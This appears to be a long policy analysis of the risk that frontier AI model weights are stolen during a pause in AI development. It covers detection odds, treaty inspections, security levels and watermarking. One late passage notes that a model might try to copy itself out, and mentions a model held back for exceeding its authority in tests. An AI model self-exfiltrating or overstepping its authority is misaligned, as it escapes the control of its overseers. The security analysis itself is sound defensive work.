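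Stolen weights are worth less to a rival the longer they take to copy. After the first theft, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that copying the roughly ten terabytes of the next model would take more than three months. By then, a rival two or three months behind would have built an equally good model itself. Stealing the weights would save it no time and could get its spies caught.

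A pause that freezes the gap between rivals removes this protection. If a rival is three months behind and has agreed not to catch up, stealing the weights still gives it a model it could not otherwise have, whether the theft takes three months or a year. Defences that slow a theft, such as upload limits, then help only if the thief is caught, because delay alone no longer makes the theft pointless.

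The argument is also weaker if theft gets easier. One reader who commented on a draft of the scenario later thought China would probably have stolen the weights again, because models were becoming smaller relative to the training they received and better compression was making upload limits less effective.

### Seventeen months or five

The number of months a rival needs to catch up may be a poor measure of what stolen weights are worth if the stolen model can help build its successors. AI safety researchers have discussed a scenario in which a leader, X, has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. X could train a much better model in four months and a superintelligent one in another four. A rival, Y, has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step would take it about 20 months.

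If Y can't steal the model, it needs about 18 months to build one as good, and X can be fairly confident that this will take at least 12. X fears that Y could then reach superintelligence in as little as five more months. X therefore has at least 17 months for safety work and negotiation, and could use more than half its computing power for safety and still finish first. If Y steals the model, it skips the 12 months of catching up, so X can rely on only five.

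The theft saves Y 12 months, but it may harm X more than that figure suggests. Suppose X needs a year to make its next model safe. A 17-month lead gives it enough time, but the theft cuts that lead to five months, so X has to either race ahead with an unsafe model or let Y overtake it. Losing 12 months from a five-year lead would matter much less. The simple formula treats every month of lead as equally valuable, so it can understate the damage from theft when the race is close.

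The figures of 17 and five months are cautious estimates. On the scenario's central estimates, Y would take about 58 months without the theft and 40 with it. If X knew this, it would have plenty of time either way, but because it is uncertain about Y's progress, it plans for five months. The scenario also assumes that Y's weaker computing resources slow it by only a factor of five. If the final steps needed more computing power than Y could obtain, stealing the model would help it much less.

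*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, similarly argues that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China, but that stealing an automated AI researcher just before progress accelerated could wipe out the American lead. It says a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. A held model's weights could therefore become more valuable during a pause if a rival gained the computers or knowledge to use them better.

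### Dangers that outlast the lead

The falling value in the formula is what stolen weights are worth to a rival that wants to compete, not to a thief who wants to hack power stations or build a weapon. If a Chinese company builds a model as good as the held one but keeps it private and supervises its users, a criminal still gains a great deal from a stolen copy of the held model with no safeguards.

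The danger of theft by countries and criminals that could never build a frontier model may last until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. After that, theft adds little, because they can download the open model instead. The wait is now short, because the best open-weight model is about three months behind the public frontier by Raschka's measure. If a coordinated pause also stopped developers from releasing better open-weight models, theft would remain the only way for these groups to get a model that capable.

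Suppose that misuse of a stolen model would do as much harm as losing two months of lead. This figure is arbitrary, and some people would put it far higher. At a theft hazard of 0.02 a month, the expected loss from a three-year unilateral pause would then be equivalent to about 1.4 months of lead, three-quarters of it from misuse. If a comparable open-weight model appeared after a year, the expected loss would fall to 0.77 months. The race alone would account for 0.35 months in both cases, because the gap between rivals closes after six months.

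Running a stolen model also gets cheaper. Suppose the computers needed to run it cost $1 million at the start of a pause and their price halves every two years. They would cost about $350,000 after three years and about $31,000 after ten. A thief who could not afford to use the weights in the first year may be able to in the tenth, and a state that stole them early could by then find many more buyers for a copy.

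Some harmful uses don't need many computers even now. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon may need only a few answers from the model. A small group with a stolen model could therefore be dangerous without the data centres needed to compete with a frontier developer.

Time can also help the defenders. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare for abilities that criminals will soon have. If a developer used the model it was holding back to find and fix software flaws, a stolen copy would be less useful for hacking. This would do much less to reduce the danger from weapons, for which there may be no quick defence. The danger from misuse could therefore rise or fall during a pause, and it may not fall at the same rate as the leader's advantage.

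### Could better security make racing worse?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that protecting weights always makes the world safer. If a country can't see what its rival has built, it may assume the rival is ahead and speed up. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there's a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each spends more to protect itself, notices the other doing the same, and spends more again. If each could get at the other's models, both would know that neither was ahead. These researchers therefore think the world might be more stable if the major powers could steal one another's models. They hold this view tentatively, and are unsure whether better security makes racing worse overall.

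*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* gives a second reason. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's weights, the winner doesn't stay ahead for long. That makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening, so both sides have less reason to hurry. Better security could therefore give them more reason to race, but the post presents this as a possible side effect and doesn't claim that better security is harmful on balance.

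A developer could let a rival test its model without giving away the weights. But the rival couldn't easily tell whether the model was the developer's strongest, or whether the developer had made it perform worse on purpose. Spies might be able to find this out without copying anything.

Theft is also a risky way to learn how good a rival's model is, because the country that steals the model can then use it, and may get help with building the next one. Inspectors, by contrast, can count another country's nuclear warheads without acquiring any. After a theft, the leader may speed up to stay ahead of a rival that now has its best work, as in the scenario with 17 months and five.

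More information about a rival doesn't always help either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a mathematical study of two firms that can each stop racing. When the firms partly trust each other, making it easier to see whether a rival has stopped can backfire at first, because each prefers to wait for the other to stop. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping becomes the sensible choice for both. When trust is low, they race to disaster in every stable outcome. A country that steals a model once learns only what its rival had on that day, so the theft doesn't provide the fast detection that makes stopping sensible in the study.

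The argument from lower stakes applies better before training, when a developer that expects its weights to be stolen may decide that a new model isn't worth building. Once it has built the model and decided to hold it back, weak security can no longer discourage that investment, though it may discourage the next one.

Whether strong security comes before or after a powerful model is trained may matter more than how strong it eventually becomes. A developer might build such a model for commercial reasons, with weak security, and lose it to a foreign state. The developer's government would then lock down the company and race to build something better, because the rival already had the old model. That would combine the harm from theft with the secrecy that worries the sceptics. If strong security were in place before training, the developer's government would have a larger lead and more time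 to negotiate a pause.

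## Theft that nobody notices, and its effect on a coordinated pause

Even a government that negotiated a pause while it had a long lead and strong security could lose that lead without finding out. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can learn of the theft only indirectly, perhaps from a log entry, an informer or a suspiciously good model somewhere else. In a coordinated pause, a careful thief can keep any such model hidden.

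### The chance of theft after a quiet pause

Write P for the chance that someone steals the weights by a given date, and d for the chance that the developer would know about such a theft by then. If the developer has heard nothing, the chance that someone has a copy is:

P × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − P × d)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that thieves copy the weights during a three-year pause, and a 50% chance that the developer detects the theft if it happens. Out of 100 such pauses, thieves would copy the weights in 30, and developers would detect 15 of those thefts. Developers would detect no theft in the other 85 pauses, but thieves would have the weights in 15 of them. If a developer detects no theft in three years, there is therefore still about an 18% chance that the weights have been stolen.

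The table uses the illustrative theft rate of 1% a month. The last column assumes that all thefts are eventually discovered, half of them within a year.

| Length of pause | Chance of theft | After silence, if 20% of thefts come to light | If 50% do | If 90% do | If all do eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 11% | 9% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| 3 years | 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% | 15% |
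| 5 years | 45% | 40% | 29% | 8% | 17% |
| 10 years | 70% | 65% | 54% | 19% | 17% |

If half of all thefts are never discovered, a developer that has seen no sign of theft for ten years should think it more likely than not that someone has its weights. But if every theft is eventually discovered, the chance levels off at about 17%, because only fairly recent thefts can still be secret. The risk in a long pause therefore depends heavily on whether some thefts are never discovered.

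A 90% detection rate would be ambitious. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), nuclear safeguards aim for about that chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than people looking for stolen model weights, because they can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing.

Dean is much more optimistic in the forecast that accompanies AI 2027. He expects the US government to learn of China's theft within a month, but gives no reason. If every theft were discovered within a month, only a theft from the last month could still be secret. If no theft had been discovered, the chance that one had happened would then be about 1%, however long the pause had lasted.

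Evidence from real espionage suggests much slower discovery than Dean assumes. At the rate implied by Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, only about 16% of thefts would be discovered within 30 days, and three of the Manhattan Project's spies went undetected for more than five years. Dean's assumption may suit his scenario better than it suits a pause. In his scenario, two countries are racing, so China has a strong reason to use the model at once, which could reveal the theft, whereas a thief during a pause can wait to use it.

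### How a pact can fail while everyone seems to comply

Suppose countries A and B agree to a five-year pause when A's best model is six months ahead of B's. In the eighth month of the pause, B's spies copy A's best model. A doesn't notice the theft, and B now has a model as good as A's.

B could keep the copy in reserve, which takes some storage and a handful of people who know about it. The rest of B's AI industry continues to obey the pact, so inspectors who visit its data centres find nothing wrong. If the pact ends, B starts from A's best model instead of six months behind it.

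B could also develop the model in secret. If the hidden project advanced at half A's pre-pause pace, it would make 26 months' worth of progress in the remaining 52 months. Even at a tenth of A's pace, B would end up about five months ahead. Meanwhile, A would have stopped training and seen reports that every declared site was following the rules. It might even vote to extend the pause because the pause seemed to be working.

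*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country has to respond when its partner in a pause starts advancing in secret. In the paper's illustrative example, a country that begins six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheats at the start. If it cheats two years in, it needs only 5.7 months, because its computing power has kept growing. Deterring faster cheating takes more monitoring. After about 19 months, the burden of that monitoring outweighs at least one country's gains from the pact, so voluntary cooperation can't last.

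Theft shortens this response time far more abruptly than growing computing power does. A country that has copied the leader's weights doesn't need to catch up, even in the first month. The leader would have a strong reason to leave the pact or demand new terms if it knew about the theft, but it keeps pausing because it thinks it has months to respond.

Theft also makes cheating more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements by how much the first country to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. That improvement is larger if the country can start from its rival's best model.

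### Thieves inside and outside the pact

A party to the pact has the strongest reason to keep a theft secret. Its stolen copy stays valuable for as long as the others pause, and it could face sanctions or the end of the pact if the theft were discovered. It probably also has the data centres and experts to use the model well.

A country outside the pact hasn't promised to pause, so it has less to hide, though it may lack the chips to develop the model further. The parties would share an interest in stopping that country, and their agreement could survive the theft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty that covers this kind of threat. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligent AI.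 The treaty would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join and would let members sabotage or bomb a dangerous project as a last resort.

A criminal group usually wants money, so it has to demand a ransom, find a buyer or use the model in attacks, and each of these could expose the theft. But if it sells a copy to a member of the pact, the buyer has a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

The table splits the 30% chance of theft over three years among these thieves. All the inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that at most one theft happens.

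| Thief | Chance of theft | Chance it would come to light | Chance it has happened, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the pact | 20% | 30% | 16% |
| Outside country | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| Criminal group | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |

The absence of any sign of theft is good evidence that criminals haven't stolen the weights, but poor evidence that a party to the pact hasn't. In this example, parties account for two-thirds of the risk at the start and more than four-fifths of the risk that remains after three years with no sign of theft. Theft by a party is also the kind that would damage the pact most.

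### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A country can break an arms agreement for many years while appearing to keep it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked civilian and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. One site, at Obolensk near Moscow, had at least 40 fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall.

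Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and for years outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. The decisive evidence came in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-in-command, confirmed his account after defecting to the United States in 1992.

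An AI pact might do better than the convention, which had no inspections, because most proposals for an AI pause depend on them. But a stolen file is much easier to hide than 40 giant tanks and a workforce the size of a small town. Only developing the model in secret would require anything like Biopreparat's people and buildings.

The stakes also differ, because a secret lead in AI might overturn the balance of power. The Soviet breach didn't overturn it, since the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.

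The case suggests that a defector is unlikely to expose a secret AI project. If Biopreparat employed about 35,000 people throughout those 14 years, it had one defector, Pasechnik, in roughly half a million person-years. At that rate, a secret project with 500 staff would have about a 0.5% chance of producing a defector in five years. The comparison is crude, since most of Biopreparat's staff couldn't easily leave the country and few can have known about the whole programme. AI researchers who fear what they're building might also be more willing to speak out.

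### Searching for people and computers

Intelligence gathering may still be the best way to discover a theft that the developer missed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews to look for secret AI projects, and rates such methods as highly feasible within a year.

There are few enough top AI researchers that monitors could interview them and notice if several left their jobs for no obvious reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on research. None of these methods would reveal a stolen copy that nobody was using. A stolen model that could do AI research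 might also reduce the number of people a secret project needed.

Monitors could also look for the computers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The paper concludes that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. It cites a search by Epoch AI that located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That search covered only large sites and used public information, so intelligence agencies should do better.

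*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could technically hide 100,000 chips in an undersea data centre, but that hiding them in an ordinary industrial building would be much easier. Staff could come and go without attracting attention, and equipment could arrive in normal deliveries.

A thief might need far fewer chips than that. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The example model in Brown and colleagues has weights that take up 3,600 gigabytes, but fourfold compression would shrink them to 900, small enough to fit. A thief could therefore run a frontier model of that size, slowly and for a few users, on computers that the treaty would let anyone own. Training it further would take more memory and many more chips, so monitoring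 large sites is more useful against secret development than against simple possession.

### Watermarks in stolen weights

If investigators obtained a suspicious model, a forensic watermark, which is a signature hidden in the weights, could show where it came from. Brown and colleagues encoded a copy's time and place of origin, such as a particular server, and spread the code across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. Adding it took a tenth of a second. After they trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might, they could still read the whole signature without errors.

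The tests didn't cover deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and 1.2 million tokens is very little training for a state with its own data centres. A thief could also distil the stolen model into a new one, whose weights wouldn't contain the watermark.

The bigger limitation for a coordinated pause is that someone has to examine the thief's weights to find the watermark. If B keeps its copy on a military computer, A can't examine it. So watermarks are better for proving and tracing a theft than for discovering one. If every server held a differently marked copy, a recovered copy would show which server it was stolen from, and the developer could close that route.

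A pact could make watermarks more useful by letting inspectors check the weights in every declared data centre for other parties' watermarks. Each country would have to let foreign inspectors read its weights, which it might see as another opportunity to steal them. The check would also miss any copy that B stored outside those data centres.

### What treaty inspections would miss

MIRI's draft mainly aims to stop anyone from creating new, more capable models. It bans training above a fixed amount of computation, requires all larger groups of chips to be kept in monitored sites, and tracks new chips from the factory onward. These measures would make it much harder for B to develop a stolen model in secret.

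They would do little to reveal the theft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it's much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. A held model that B has copied is the harder case, because it already exists. None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with the theft of weights, although an appendix recommends better security for AI projects.

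The draft also allows inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But a council must approve each one by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, though a country with ordinary military secrets to protect might refuse too.

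Inspections could create new opportunities for theft. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips, and the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of models trained under supervision. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of training sites, and its limit on training means the copied models would mostly be weaker than existing frontier models. But each inspector with access to a sensitive site is another person a spy agency could recruit.

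One way to reduce this conflict is to control the weights with special hardware. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that such hardware could both protect the weights and let other countries verify promises about who has access to them. It would have to be in place before the pause, since it can't recover a copy that someone has already made.

### Ending a sound pause or keeping a failed one

If a country has detected no theft after three years of a pause, but there's an 18% chance that one went unnoticed, it has to decide whether to keep pausing. If it assumes theft and resumes training, there's an 82% chance that it has ended the pause when nothing had been stolen, while if it assumes no theft and keeps pausing, there's an 18% chance that it's falling behind a rival that has its best model.

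If the country wants to minimise expected harm, it should end the pause only if continuing a failed pause would do more than about 4.7 times as much harm as ending a sound one (82 divided by 18, using unrounded figures). With a 50% detection rate, the table's figures put this threshold at about 2.4 after five years and below one after ten. Detecting no theft therefore becomes a weaker reason to continue as the pause gets longer.

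The calculation should count only harm that ending the pause could still prevent. Resuming development doesn't retrieve the stolen copy, and if B has been keeping it in reserve, A's decision to resume might prompt B to use it. Some advocates of a pause want developers to delete their most capable models. That would rule out later thefts, but if B had already made a copy, it would leave B as the only country with the model.

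Both sides can reason this way even if nobody has stolen anything. A may resume training because it suspects B of theft, and B may resume because it expects A to. A side that already wants to leave the pause can also use an accusation as a pretext. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty, while alleging that the United States hadn't complied.

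Rules that penalise open withdrawal could encourage secret cheating. Under MIRI's draft, a country must give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and, during that time, give up its larger groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. This guards against a sudden race, but a country that suspected theft might stay in and start its own secret project. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and racing.

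A country worried about an undetected theft could investigate before deciding whether to end the pause. If an investigation had a 60% chance of finding a real theft, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of theft from 18% to 8%. The parties could agree in advance how to carry out such investigations, so that asking for one didn't amount to an accusation.

A report of theft would also leave doubts. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 50% chance of reporting a real theft over three years and a 10% chance of reporting one that never happened. If the probability of theft was 30% before the report, the report raises it only to 68%. B would deny the theft whether or not it happened, and A might be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the spy who supplied it.

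## The security level that a brief or a multi-year pause requires

A developer that can't count on discovering a theft has to rely mostly on preventing one, and a longer pause needs better prevention. Suppose a developer will accept a 10% chance of theft over the whole pause. If the monthly chance of theft is constant, it can be at most 5.1% for a two-month pause, 0.87% for one year, 0.29% for three years and 0.09% for ten. The limit for a ten-year pause is almost 60 times lower than the limit for a two-month pause.

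The 10% limit is arbitrary, and it may be far too high for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. With a limit of 1%, the developer would have to keep the monthly rate below 0.5% for a two-month pause, 0.08% for a one-year pause and 0.03% for a three-year pause.

A coordinated pause is harder to protect because several developers may each hold a model. Suppose there are five, and the parties want no more than a 10% chance that anyone steals any of the models in three years. Each developer then has to keep its risk of theft below 0.06% a month. If just one of them has a 1% monthly risk, the chance of at least one theft over the three years is 30% or more, however careful the other four are.

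### Putting numbers on a security level

RAND's security levels don't specify a probability or a period, so they don't provide a monthly rate of theft. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 adds both. A developer reaches one of his levels if it has a 95% chance of defeating the matching attacker's attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If the attacker tries again every two months, with a 5% chance of success each time, the chance of theft is 26% after one year, 46% after two and 60% after three.

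AI safety researchers have also debated a definition of SL5 that covers a longer period. Under this definition, even one of China's three highest-priority hacking operations of the year would have only a 10% to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years. If the odds stayed the same in later years, the chance of theft within five years would be between 23% and 43%.

| Length of pause | Highest monthly rate for a 10% limit | Theft with 95% protection per two months | Theft with 80–90% protection per two years |
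|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.1% | 5% | 1–2% |
| 1 year | 0.87% | 26% | 5–11% |
| 2 years | 0.44% | 46% | 10–20% |
| 3 years | 0.29% | 60% | 15–28% |
| 5 years | 0.18% | 79% | 23–43% |
| 10 years | 0.09% | 95% | 41–67% |

A developer that met the AI 2027 definition could stay within the 10% limit for about four months. One that met the two-year definition could do so for 11 months to two years. To stay within the limit for ten years, a developer would need about a 98% chance of preventing theft in each two-year period, which is much higher than either definition requires.

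These conversions assume that the attacker keeps trying and that each attempt has the same, independent chance of success, which could greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the 5% is the chance that the defences have a flaw this attacker can exploit, and that the first attempt always finds any such flaw. Later attempts would then add no risk, and the risk after three years would still be 5% instead of 60%.

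The true figure is probably in between, because new software flaws and newly recruited insiders give an attacker more chances. The conversions could also be too low, because an attacker may learn from each failure or may be most of the way through a staged campaign that began before the pause. More than one state may also be trying. If two states each made an independent attempt every two months, and each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of theft in the first year would be 46%.

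The AI 2027 definition is also a weak guide for long pauses because Dean defines his levels partly by how fast a thief could copy the weights out. A developer could meet the two-month test by slowing its outgoing connections until copying took three months, and a thief who stayed hidden could still finish during a one-year pause. Two months is also shorter than a standard state operation on RAND's scale of attackers, which Dean keeps and which gives such an operation a year. The two-year definition leaves time for an operation of that length, so it is the better starting point for a long pause.

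### Can anyone protect the weights for two years?

A critic who used to work in formal security rejects the two-year definition. The critic thinks no set of measures could give a file that people are using 80% protection for two years if stealing it were a top priority for a leading state's spies, and that the only way to be that safe would be not to create the model. The critic also thinks RAND's list leaves out many ordinary spying techniques.

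The critic doubts that any company would adopt the strictest measures, such as complete isolation and control of the supply chain. In the critic's experience, organisations asked for very high security, refused to do what it required, and then adopted something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, is more hopeful about protecting weights, though he agrees that security is hard and that companies will never keep all their research secrets. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody who uses it needs to read the weights directly. He argues that a developer can therefore let questions and answers through while limiting how much data leaves the data centre. He imagines a data centre that allows only approved types of traffic, up to a daily limit, and requires several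 people to agree before anyone moves the weights.

Brundage points out that nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York or San Francisco, although many people would like to. Companies also protect the private keys behind secure websites. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

The nuclear comparison is weak because a stolen warhead is missing from its owner's stock, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. A long record without a known theft would therefore be much less reassuring for weights than for warheads. The keys are a closer comparison, since a thief can copy them too. But a key is tiny and does one narrow job inside specialised hardware, while a frontier model needs many chips and a lot of software to run.

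A pause weakens the critic's argument in some ways. The critic was talking about a file in use, but a developer can leave a held model switched off. Brundage thinks companies avoid strict security mainly because it slows research and product releases, and a developer that has stopped both would lose less by adopting it. But staff who still want to study the held model may resist losing access to it.

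A coordinated pause also undermines part of Brundage's case. He wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one, so that a rival would rather build its own. But a rival that has promised not to build one would break the pact by doing so, and inspectors would probably notice. Secret theft could then be attractive even if it were very expensive.

The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about the measures Brundage relies on. Some thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work without stopping thieves. Some said the weights couldn't be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unrealistic. The experts did overwhelmingly see confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted except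 while processing it, as the next big improvement, though it wasn't ready for large-scale use in 2024.

Brundage and the critic disagree less than they seem to. Brundage argues that good weight security is possible and worth paying for. He doesn't claim an 80% chance of success over two years against a state that makes stealing the weights its top priority, so his argument could hold even if the critic is right about that figure. For planning a long pause, it seems safer to treat an 80–90% chance over two years as a target that nobody has shown to be achievable.

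### Where developers stand

Most frontier developers were probably far below SL5 in 2025. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 at the end of 2024, mainly because so many of their employees could work with the weights. He thought Google might be at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Security professionals he polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

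Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, gave a slightly better picture in her talk *Security*. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. This was her own impression, since the companies don't publish their levels.

ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's safety levels. In May 2025, days before announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard, according to *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with any access to systems that process weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt wasn't convinced, because outsiders didn't know how many employees it exempted. He also argued that even ASL-4 security, the next level up, wouldn't withstand a determined attack by a state.

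Anthropic's 2026 policy seems stricter about insiders. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that the policy now requires Anthropic's security to cover insiders, and recommends that all AI companies protect their weights even from their own chief executives. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that SL4 is now a recommendation for the industry, because Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI also says that Anthropic hasn't lowered any of its existing protections.

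Anthropic and OpenAI may now be at a higher security level than in the 2025 estimates, because in 2026 Anthropic reduced access to its weights and OpenAI moved engineers into security work. Anthropic still writes that it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including protection against theft. A developer planning a long pause shouldn't assume it is close to SL5 without an independent test.

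### How long SL5 would take

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 wasn't yet possible and warned that some of the work to reach it could take years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, judges that the United States is still years from being able to protect frontier models against the most capable states.

In May 2025, Thiergart's task force aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the work needed to happen in one to two years and was already about three years late. The draft standard from March 2026 aims for 2028 or 2029. These are targets for when developers could choose to adopt SL5, and a developer might then need another six months to put everything into operation.

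Dean gives the shortest estimate. In his scenario, the United States and China each take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, but only with top-priority government support and the help of AI that is by then better than humans at computer security. Many of the security professionals he polled also expected SL5 to require that level of government support and take more than six months. His estimate starts from SL3, so a developer still at SL2 would need longer.

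The estimates differ partly because some assume the slow preparation has already happened. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that might one day need the highest levels to plan early for buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but it advises organisations that need to move up several levels within a few years to start the slowest parts of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

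A developer could protect a model it is withholding sooner than it could protect its whole business. Nevo proposes small secure sites that could run models but not train them, partly to test security technology before anyone builds a full-scale facility. These sites could also provide emergency storage for models that turn out after training to need SL5. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability at the end of training would be in that position. According to Nevo, full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, a high price for protecting one model that isn't on sale.

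### What the draft SL5 standard demands

Thiergart and colleagues describe a research network with no connection to outside networks. Inside it, smaller zones called Weight Enclaves contain the machines that can read the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, and a physical limit restricts how much data can leave it. To move more data than that between enclaves, staff have to carry it on encrypted storage devices.

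Machines inside an enclave run only software that staff have tested and digitally signed, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. AI systems that do research can run experiments in confined areas elsewhere on the isolated network. This setup would let a developer keep using a held model during a pause without giving its researchers direct access to the weights.

The buildings would follow many of the rules for American facilities that handle classified intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. Everyone would enter through two interlocking doors, so an intruder couldn't slip in behind an employee. Spies can extract information from the radio signals that computers emit, so shielding around the racks would reduce the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

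The chips may be the hardest part to prepare in time. The draft calls for AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls their host computer or has the chips themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for protection, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Chip makers have to add these protections before manufacturing starts, so a developer can't get them quickly once a pause has begun.

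The draft requires a limit on outgoing data as a last line of defence. A longer pause needs a tighter limit. In the example from Brown and colleagues, the compressed weights take up 900 gigabytes. For copying them to take longer than the pause, the developer could let out no more than about 15 gigabytes a day during a two-month pause, 2.5 gigabytes a day during a one-year pause, or 0.25 gigabytes a day during a ten-year pause.

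Even 0.25 gigabytes is roughly 60 million tokens of plain text, far more than a small research team could read in a day. A held model could therefore remain useful under a data limit too low for a public service. But the limit works only if it applies to every network connection.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the most capable states. They also doubt that current tools can reliably detect data designed to corrupt an AI model or trick it into misbehaving.

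These problems matter less for a held model. A developer that isn't training anything doesn't need fast links between distant sites, and a model that is switched off can't be manipulated through its inputs. The limits of private vetting remain a problem even if nobody uses the model, because the people guarding it still need to be vetted.

The draft also mentions the risk that a model might try to copy itself out, but its first version has no measures aimed specifically at that. This is a serious gap for a developer that is holding a model back because the model exceeded its authority in tests. The draft also covers only the parts of SL5 that take longest to prepare, so a developer that followed all of it would still need many ordinary security measures.

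### Starting a pause before the defences are ready

A developer may have to start a pause with whatever security it has. Suppose the theft rate is 2.6% a month for the first year, roughly what the AI 2027 definition implies. Better security then lowers the rate to 0.5% a month, close to the stronger end of the two-year definition. The chance of theft over three years is 35%, and most of that comes from the first year, when the chance is 27%.

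| Time until security improves | Theft before the improvement | Theft by the end of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ready on the first day | None | 17% |
| 6 months | 15% | 27% |
| 1 year | 27% | 35% |
| 18 months | 38% | 43% |
| 2 years | 47% | 50% |
| Never | – | 61% |

If a three-year pause began in January 2027 and the developer didn't reach SL5 until mid-2028, the developer would have weaker security for half the pause. In the example, that means a 43% chance of theft. Activating SL5 within six months, which is the task force's aim, would reduce this to 27%, but only if the developer had already done the slow work.

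Even perfect security can't make up for a long earlier period of weak security. At 2.6% a month, the chance of theft reaches 10% after four months, so a developer with a 10% limit would have to make theft impossible from then on. If it could only reduce the monthly rate to 0.1%, it would have less than three months to do so.

This makes temporary measures at the start especially valuable. A developer could switch the model off, delete spare copies, put one encrypted copy in an offline vault and divide the key among several people. If that cut the rate from 2.6% to 1% during the first year, the three-year risk would fall from 35% to 21%. The developer would be unable to use the model for a year, even for safety research, and would have to be sure it had found every copy.

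A developer that expects to hold its next model for years could delay training until it can store the weights securely, so that the weights never exist while its security is weak.

### Matching security to the length of the pause

Choosing a security level for each length of pause is a matter of judgement. The choices in the table assume that leading states want the model and that the developer accepts a 10% chance of theft.

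SL3 may be reasonable for a pause of a few weeks. It isn't designed to stop states, but a state that can steal the weights that quickly could probably have done so without the pause. If the model is too dangerous to risk such a theft, it needs stronger security whether or not there is a pause.

If rivals soon build equally good models, a three-year unilateral pause requires less security than a coordinated one, unless the main worry is misuse by criminals.

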